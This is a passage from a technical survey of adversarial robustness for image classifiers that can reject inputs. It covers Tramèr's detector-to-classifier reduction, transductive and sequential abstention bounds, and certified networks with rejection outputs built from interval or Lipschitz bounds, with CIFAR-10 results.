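A network with paired dummy classes never rejects an input, so its score is ordinary robust accuracy at the full budget. It should be compared with classifiers at that same budget, not at half of it. In Tramèr's construction, the search would never begin, so g would be the original system.

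DUCAT's claim of 58.61% at 8/255 was therefore stronger than the same score would be for a detector. A detector with that score would imply only a classifier with 58.61% at 4/255, where the plain 18-layer network already had 63.90%. As a classifier, DUCAT matched the best 18-layer entry on RobustBench without using that network's synthetic training images, which was a reason to doubt the result even before DAWA.

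A designer could turn the same network into a detector by rejecting every image whose highest output is a dummy. The detector would reject some images that the paired rule classifies correctly, but its task would be easier, because an attacked image whose highest output is a wrong class's dummy would count as safe instead of as an error.

### Attacks in random directions

The reduction assumes that the defender knows which points the attacker can reach, fixes the system before the attack, and has to recover the label of the original image. If one of these assumptions fails, rejection can help by far more than a factor of two.

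In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (2020, since retitled *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*), Balcan, Blum and colleagues study an attacker who changes a network's inner features. Because a tiny change to an image can move its features a long way, their model lets the attacker move the feature vector F(x) any distance, but only within a random subspace that passes through it. The attacker knows the subspace but can't choose it.

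Without rejection the defender loses, however well the features separate the classes. For any classifier and any δ > 0, there is a class for which the following holds on at least a 1 − δ share of its images: in a random direction, the attacker finds a wrong label with probability at least ½ − δ. The proof compares volumes:

1. Draw a ball in feature space so large that moving its centre to any typical image hardly changes it.
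2. The classifier has to label the whole ball, so some class fills at most half of it.
3. From an image of that class, a random point in the ball has a wrong label about half the time.
4. An attacker who can choose the distance along a random direction does at least as well.

With rejection, a simple rule works. It finds the nearest training example in feature space, returns that example's class if the distance is below a threshold τ, and otherwise rejects. Let r be the distance from F(x) to the nearest training example of another class, m the number of training examples and n₂ the number of features. To get a wrong answer, the attacker must come within τ of an example of another class. If the attacker moves along a random line and τ is small compared with r, the chance that the line passes close enough is at most of the order of

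m (cτ/r)^(n₂ − 1),

where c is a constant. For a random subspace of dimension n₃, the exponent becomes n₂ − n₃ and r shrinks by a factor of √(1 − n₃/n₂). The rule also accepts most clean images if each class is sufficiently clustered. If balls of radius τ/2, each holding enough of the data, cover all but a share δ of every class, then with high probability it rejects at most that share.

For 512 features the bound is practically zero once cτ is well below r, but real features fit its assumptions less well. Balcan and colleagues computed the strongest attack along a random line for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier on the features failed every time. With τ = 2, the nearest-neighbour rule on features trained with labels rejected no clean images and misclassified 33.4% of attacked ones. Deleting training examples within distance 2 of another class reduced this to 4.8%, but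 the rule then rejected 3.3% of clean images.

This result gives a good detector where no good classifier exists, which is consistent with the reduction because the reduction's classifier needs information that the defender lacks here. Tramèr's classifier searches every point the attacker could have started from. In this model those points form a line or subspace that changes with each image, and only the attacker knows which one. If the classifier were given the subspace, it could search there, and the accepted points it found would have the right label with high probability. Otherwise it would have to search the entire feature space, which contains accepted points of every class.

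The result has little bearing on PGD on pixels, because a PGD attacker doesn't pick the direction at random. The model fits better where nobody chose the direction with the classifier in mind. Balcan and colleagues suggest changes in brightness, contrast or rotation as examples.

### Arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, put no limit on how the attacker changes an input, but they let the learner see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to reject. This advance access to the test inputs makes the setting transductive.

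The task has two classes, and the true labelling function f belongs to a known family C. The bounds depend on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of points that functions in C can label in every possible way. The learner gets n labelled training inputs from a distribution P. The attacker starts with n fresh test inputs from P and replaces as many as they like with anything. The algorithm, Rejectron, then works as follows:

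1. Choose a function h in C that fits the training data.
2. Look for another function in C that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2 with the inputs that remain.
4. Otherwise stop, and label the remaining inputs with h.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron mislabels at most a share ε* of the altered test set, and would have rejected at most a share ε* of the original one, where

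ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

For a family of VC dimension 10 and 100,000 training inputs, ε* is about 6%. The error bound holds because f is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted inputs, f would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The rejection bound holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input, and the original test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

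Both rejection and the unlabelled test inputs are necessary. If the training distribution P puts all its weight on one point, the training data give no information about the labels of other points, so a learner that cannot reject has to guess them. Rejection alone is not enough, because an attacker who finds a single accepted error can fill the test set with copies of it. A learner with access to all the unlabelled test inputs can detect that cluster.

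This bound is close to the best possible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families, the error and rejection rates must add up to at least a constant times √(d/n). Ordinary learning, where training and test inputs have the same distribution, achieves an error rate of roughly d/n.

A detector for unlimited changes does not give a classifier for unlimited changes in Rejectron's setting, even though half of an unlimited budget is still unlimited. In that setting, the correct answer is f(x̃), the label of the altered input itself, so if the attacker replaces a cat with a genuine dog, "dog" is correct. Tramèr's definition keeps the label of the original image, so with an unlimited budget no detector could be safe on both cats and dogs. Rejectron also chooses what to reject after the attack, and its guarantee covers the share of errors in a batch, not every point an attacker might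 reach.

The method has not carried over well to neural networks. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, report that it performed poorly against GMSA, an attack designed for transductive defences. They return to small perturbations and combine advance access to the test inputs with Tramèr's converse, so that the system rejects any input within ε/3 of a classifier's boundary. If the family contains a classifier with no robust error at 2ε/3, the error is at most

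(d log 2n + log(1/δ))/n.

An earlier guarantee for the transductive setting without rejection needed a classifier with no robust error at 2ε, so the new guarantee covers perturbations three times as large on the same data. However, the learner may fail to find a classifier that meets its conditions, and then there is no guarantee. When the learner doesn't see the test inputs in advance, the bounds that Palumbo and colleagues list grow exponentially with the VC dimension, whether or not the system can reject. This agrees with Tramèr's conclusion that rejection alone doesn't reduce the data needed.

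On CIFAR-10, the practical version of their method reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255, which they compare with 66.6%, then the best figure for classifiers at the same budget. Tramèr's reduction suggests comparing it with classifiers at 4/255, which had reached 79% by then. The transductive setting isn't identical to Tramèr's, but much of the apparent lead probably comes from rejection being easier than correct classification.

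### Prediction one input at a time

In many applications, inputs arrive one at a time and the system must respond to each before it sees the next. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider T such rounds. In each round, the input is either a random draw from a fixed distribution or anything the attacker chooses, and the learner is not told which. The learner answers 0, 1 or ⊥ (reject) and then sees the true label. The same function, from a known family, determines every true label. Wrong answers count as errors on every input, but rejections count as errors only on the random draws.

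The simplest family consists of thresholds on a line, where every point below some unknown number has label 0 and every point above it has label 1. Either label is possible in the gap between the highest point labelled 0 so far and the lowest point labelled 1. An attacker can keep choosing points in this gap and cause errors in a constant share of the rounds if the learner must always answer.

A learner that rejects inside the gap is never wrong. Among n random draws, only the nearest one on each side of the threshold can lie in the gap left by the others. Inserted points can only narrow the gap, so the n-th random draw falls in it with probability at most 2/n. Over T rounds, the expected number of penalised rejections is only about 2 log T.

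For richer families, this rule rejects too often. Goel and colleagues assume that the learner is given the distribution of the random draws, and they measure the remaining uncertainty by the probability that k fresh draws could still be labelled in every possible way. For each input, the learner computes how much of that probability would remain under each of the two labels. It rejects if at least 60% would remain under both. Otherwise it answers with the label that would leave more, so every mistake removes at least 40% of the uncertainty. Once the probability is small for k draws, the learner switches to k − 1 draws.

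For a family of VC dimension d, the theorem gives at most d² log T wrong answers and 6d costly rejections on average. The steps of the published proof add up to d² + d − 2 instead of d², a small difference. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 1,500 wrong answers and 60 costly rejections, however many of the million inputs the attacker inserted.

Not knowing the distribution makes the problem much harder. For families of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues still achieve about 2√(T log T) wrong answers and √(T log T) rejections of inputs that the attacker did not insert. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, cover every family of finite VC dimension d, if the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance. For any α between 0 and ⅓, they get on the order of T^(3α) wrong answers and, apart from logarithmic factors, d² T^(1−α)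 such rejections. At α = ¼ both grow as T^(3/4).

They also prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. On one family of VC dimension 1, for every α between 0 and 1, an attacker can force any learner into at least T^α/32 wrong answers or T^(1−α)/2 penalised rejections. Yu and Blanchard give guarantees against adaptive attackers for linear classifiers and some other structured families, but the general case is open.

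The reduction doesn't apply to these results either. An inserted input has its own correct label and needn't be close to any clean input, so searching its neighbourhood for an accepted input would recover nothing. The learner also receives the true label after every round, including those in which it rejected the input, and uses it to shrink the region where it is uncertain. A CIFAR-10 detector under PGD gets no such feedback. It stays fixed while the attacker tries successive perturbations, and the attack on an image succeeds if the detector accepts a single misclassified perturbation.

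## Certified guarantees with a rejection output

No evaluator can try every perturbation, but a certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Researchers have built certified networks with a rejection output, ⊥, in two ways. Some networks learn the ⊥ logit together with the logits of the real classes. Others use a formula to compute the ⊥ logit from the other logits, so that the system rejects every input whose label it can't certify.

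### The condition and a small example

For an ordinary classifier, a certificate must show that z(y) stays above every wrong logit throughout the budget. With a rejection output, it must show that

max(z(y), z(⊥)) > z(k)

for every perturbation within the budget and every wrong class k. The true class and ⊥ can share the work, with one winning on some perturbations and the other on the rest.

An exact check is impractical for large networks, because the logits that the perturbations can produce form a very irregular set. Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses that set in a box. It works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. If a layer has weights W and biases b, and its inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, then its outputs have

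midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so IBP does the same to both ends of each interval. The bounds cost about as much as two ordinary predictions.

Suppose an image has a single colour value, x = 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. The network has two inner units, h₁ = ReLU(10x − 3) and h₂ = ReLU(5 − 10x). Its outputs are z(y) = h₁, z(⊥) = 3 − h₁ and z(k) = h₂ + 0.4.

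| Quantity | Clean value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| z(y) | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| z(⊥) | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| z(k) | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.4 |

The network labels the clean image correctly, but an ordinary certificate fails because z(y) can fall to 1 and z(k) can rise to 1.4, both at x = 0.4. The interval for z(⊥) is not enough on its own either. The larger of z(y) and z(⊥) is at least their average, which is always 1.5 because h₁ cancels out. Since 1.5 is more than 1.4, no perturbation can make the network give the wrong label. At x = 0.4 the highest output is z(⊥) = 2, so the attacker can still force a rejection even though the certificate holds.

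The general method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Baharlouei and colleagues prove that an image is safe from class k if some weights η(y) and η(⊥), which are non-negative and add up to one, keep

η(y) z(y) + η(⊥) z(⊥) − z(k)

from falling below zero anywhere in the box. (Their theorem has a sign reversed, but the proof gives this version.) Any weights that work are a valid proof, so the verifier can search for the best ones.

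The box also contains combinations that no input produces, such as h₁ = 3 together with h₂ = 1. These combinations accumulate from layer to layer, so certification can fail on an image even when no attack on it could succeed. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

### Training the classes and ⊥ together

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, train a network with K classes and one rejection class under interval bounds. The loss has three terms:

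L = L(robust) + λ₁ L(reject) + λ₂ L(clean).

- L(clean) is the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images.
- L(robust) is the highest cross-entropy that any perturbation within the budget can produce when only the true class counts as right.
- L(reject) is the corresponding worst case when ⊥ also counts as right, so each perturbation is charged the lower of the cross-entropies for y and for ⊥.

Adversarial training would estimate the two worst cases with PGD, which may miss the most harmful perturbation. This method instead uses interval bounds to compute an upper limit on each, and training lowers that limit. L(robust) still rewards the correct label at every perturbed point, so training encourages the network to use ⊥ only where it can't keep the correct class's score highest.

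The table gives results for CIFAR-10. IBP-CROWN combines interval bounds with tighter linear bounds during training. Each network was trained with a slightly larger perturbation budget than the one used in testing.

| Training | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, no rejection | 49.49% | 31.56% | 31.03% | 21.88% |
| IBP-CROWN, no rejection | 45.98% | 33.06% | 33.94% | 23.20% |
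| IBP with one rejection class | 44.40% | 36.37% | 33.63% | 32.08% |

Compared with IBP-CROWN, the network with ⊥ gains 3.3 points of certified accuracy at 8/255 and loses 1.6 points of accuracy on clean images. At 16/255, it gains 8.9 points and loses 0.3. But its certified accuracy counts rejected images as successes, and the other two networks can't reject images. Some gain is expected because rejecting adversarial examples at a given budget is about as hard as classifying them correctly at half that budget. The figures don't show how many of the certified images the network always labels correctly.

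### Why one rejection class may be too few

Baharlouei and colleagues extended the method to several rejection classes and illustrated why with a one-dimensional input x. A third of the inputs are real and cluster around 0, while the rest are adversarial and split equally between clusters around −10 and 10. The network has no hidden layers, so each logit is a straight line in x, and the lines for "real" and a single rejection class cross at most once. The network can reject everything above 5, but it then accepts the whole cluster at −10 and is wrong on 34% of inputs, slightly more than if it rejected every input. With two rejection classes, one can cover the inputs above 5 and the other those below −5, which reduces the error to about 0.4%.

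A deeper network could draw both boundaries with one rejection class, for instance by merging two rejection outputs in an extra layer that takes their maximum. But interval bounds get looser with every layer. In a test on 400 points, IBP failed to certify 13 for a two-layer network with two rejection classes and 21 for the equivalent three-layer network with one.

Extra rejection classes can also end up covering the same inputs. In the example on the line, suppose both rejection classes start by covering the inputs above 5. No small change to either one reduces the error, so training doesn't move either one to the other side. Baharlouei and colleagues call this "model degeneracy" and saw it on CIFAR-10. With a shallow network, results improved up to four rejection classes and then got worse, and with ten they were worse than with one.

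The remedy uses the weights η from the certificate, which measure how much the proof relies on each rejection class. If a class's average weight over a batch of images falls below a set minimum, the training loss adds a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall. The verifier must then choose the weights for the whole batch together, because one image's weights affect the penalty for the others. With this penalty, performance is almost the same for any number of rejection classes from four to twenty, so the number doesn't need tuning. Baharlouei and colleagues recommend one rejection class per real class. On CIFAR-10, that gives 20 outputs, as many as DUCAT has, but all ten extra outputs lead to a rejection.

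The next table compares one rejection class with several. β-CROWN is a more precise verifier than IBP. Where an inner unit's input could be positive or negative, β-CROWN treats the two cases separately, so N such units can require up to 2ᴺ cases. This is too slow for training but practical for checking a finished network.

| Rejection classes | Verifier | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
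|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | IBP | 44.40% | 36.37% | 33.63% | 32.08% |
| Several | IBP | 43.28% | 38.55% | 33.75% | 35.43% |
| Several | β-CROWN | 43.28% | 42.45% | 33.75% | 37.19% |

Baharlouei and colleagues report that using several rejection classes instead of one gains more than 5 points on CIFAR-10. In these results, the gain is that large only when the network with several rejection classes is also verified with a stronger method than the network with one. When both are verified with IBP, the gain is 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255.

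At 16/255, the network with several classes has a higher certified accuracy than clean accuracy. This is impossible under Tramèr's definition, which requires a correct label on the clean image. The certificate doesn't require this, so a clean image that the network rejects can count as certified. At least 3.4% of the test images must be rejected when clean but still counted as certified under β-CROWN, and at least 1.7% under IBP. The network's robust accuracy with rejection is at most 33.75% by Tramèr's definition. The other certified figures for networks with ⊥ may also include rejected clean images.

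The results at 8/255 also appear inconsistent. According to β-CROWN, no attack should succeed on more than 57.55% of images, but the same paper reports that 100 steps of PGD succeeded on 60.29%. The clean errors in the two tests differ slightly (56.72% and 56.44%), so the tests may have used different trained copies of the model. The PGD test may also have counted rejected clean images as errors. Without an explanation, the 38.55% from IBP is the safer figure.

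### A rejection logit computed from Lipschitz bounds

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) compute the ⊥ logit instead of learning it. A function's Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input. If B(i) is an upper bound on this constant for logit z(i), a perturbation of length at most ε changes z(i) by at most B(i)ε.

Suppose class j has the highest logit. In the worst case, z(j) falls by B(j)ε while another logit z(i) rises by B(i)ε. Class i still can't overtake class j if

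z(j) − B(j)ε > z(i) + B(i)ε.

Moving both allowances to the right-hand side and taking the strongest competitor gives the logit of ⊥:

z(⊥) = max over i ≠ j of [ z(i) + (B(i) + B(j))ε ].

The system then picks the highest of the K + 1 outputs. If that is class j, no perturbation within ε can change the underlying network's label. If it is ⊥, the bounds can't rule out a change, and the system rejects the input.

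If an image of class 1 has logits (5, 2, 1), every B(i) is 2, and ε = 0.5, then z(⊥) = 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4. This is below z(1) = 5, so the system outputs class 1. An attacker might move the logits to (4, 3, 1), which raises z(⊥) to 5 and forces a rejection. To make the system output class 2, the attacker would have to raise z(2) more than 2 above z(1), but z(1) stays at least 1 above z(2) under any perturbation within ε.

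If the underlying network labels a clean image x correctly, an attacker who perturbs x by at most ε can't get the system to accept a wrong label, even if the system rejects x itself. When the system accepts a perturbed image x′ with label j, the certificate at x′ guarantees that the network gives the same label to every point within ε of x′. Those points include x, so j is also the network's label for x, which is correct. The certificate only guarantees that the label doesn't change, so an image that the network mislabels when clean can have a certified wrong answer.

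The ⊥ logit has no weights of its own, but the rest of the network learns to keep it low. Because ⊥ is never the correct label in training, the network can reduce its loss by widening the gaps between logits or by making its outputs less sensitive to changes in the input. Leino and colleagues get an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant by multiplying together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input. This product was above ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 15.8 for a network trained with the ⊥ logit.

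Without ⊥, that network had 77.0% clean accuracy. At an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), it gave correct, certified answers on 58.4% of clean images, while the best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee certified 51.3%. Randomised smoothing, which certifies the majority answer over many noisy copies of an image, also abstains when the sampled copies don't show with enough statistical confidence which class leads. It certified 64.2%, but with a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Certifying the whole test set took about ten hours with randomised smoothing and 0.4 seconds with the Lipschitz method.

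At this budget, the rejection output doesn't raise the robustness score. Without ⊥, the underlying network keeps the correct label on at least 58.4% of images, and the system with ⊥ has a robust accuracy with rejection of exactly 58.4%. The underlying network correctly labels another 18.6% of images, but the full system rejects their clean versions. The attacker can get a wrong answer accepted only on some of the remaining 23.0%, which the network already mislabels.

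Rejection does help at larger budgets, because the system is a fast version of the detector that Tramèr builds from a classifier. It uses a formula instead of an exhaustive search. Leino and colleagues prove that the system never gives different classes to two inputs within 2ε of each other, so the score of 58.4% also holds at 72/255 if rejections of attacked images count as safe. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, had already used a different certificate as a detector, which detects every adversarial example within the budget but may also flag clean images.

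The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz bound being correct. Leino and colleagues use the power method to estimate how much each layer stretches its input. This method approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early can give a bound that is too small. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the method isn't guaranteed to be sound. After training, it replaces the calculation with a program whose correctness a computer has checked.

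### Guarantees against forced rejection

A certificate that allows either the label y or the rejection output ⊥ does not protect against forced rejection. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) recommends worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

Lipschitz bounds can provide one. A perturbation within ε reduces the lead of class j over class i by at most (B(i) + B(j))ε, and the system needs a lead of more than that amount to accept the result. If the clean lead over every other class is greater than

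2(B(i) + B(j))ε,

the attacker can force neither a wrong label nor a rejection. In the example, class 1 would need a lead of more than 4 over class 2, but it has only 3. The condition is the same as being certified at twice the budget, so a designer could report both shares for the same network at almost no extra cost.

For a network that learns ⊥, the corresponding condition is that z(y) stays above all other outputs, including z(⊥), for every perturbation within the budget. Interval bounds can check this too. Reporting it beside the usual certified accuracy would separate the images that always keep their label from those an attacker might be able to get rejected.

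### Certified accuracy in 2026

Among classifiers without rejection, those based on Lipschitz bounds lead on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the unquestioned state of the art there. Its method, CC-Dist, trains a certifiable ReLU network to imitate one that withstands attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) introduces AD-CERT, which has the highest certified accuracy among methods for ReLU networks on the paper's benchmarks, though CC-Dist generally has higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT has lower certified accuracy than SortNet, a specialised design whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

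Small differences between such methods may be due to the random seed rather than the method. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks that differ only in their random seed. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares improvements using a single training run from each earlier work.

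Smoothing with random noise can certify robustness at larger ℓ2 radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, with 85.4% clean accuracy. At a radius of 2.0, certified accuracy falls to 12.5%, even with the noise level that works better at that radius.

The results for learned rejection classes, from 2021 and 2022, show that ⊥ improved the certified scores of the interval-bound classifiers of the time if rejections counted as safe. They don't show whether a learned ⊥ would improve the Lipschitz-based networks that now lead at 8/255.

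### Clean accuracy and changes outside the budget

The networks with learned rejection classes label fewer than 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, and about a third at 16/255. The leading uncertified network on RobustBench labels 93.68% correctly. Most of this gap comes from training for certification, since the classifiers without ⊥ do only slightly better. Making the system reject more inputs wouldn't close it, because of the trade-off Al Makdah and colleagues proved.

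The certified budgets are also small. Shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by just 1/255 changes the image by 55/255 in ℓ2 norm, which is more than the 36/255 that Leino and colleagues certify. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about 3.5 times as large as theirs. The same formula can be applied to ℓ∞ perturbations, but they found that multiplying the layers' bounds gives a loose result under that norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the certified radius can't be improved if only the Lipschitz constant and the gap between the top two logits are known. A larger radius therefore requires a bigger gap, a smaller constant or more information about the network.

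These certificates cover a rotated image or one with a sticker on it only if the change fits within the budget. They also don't guarantee that a network will reject an image from outside all its classes. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) addresses that case by using interval bounds to limit the network's highest confidence everywhere within an ℓ∞ budget of such an image. If the limit is below the rejection threshold, no perturbation within the budget can get the image accepted.
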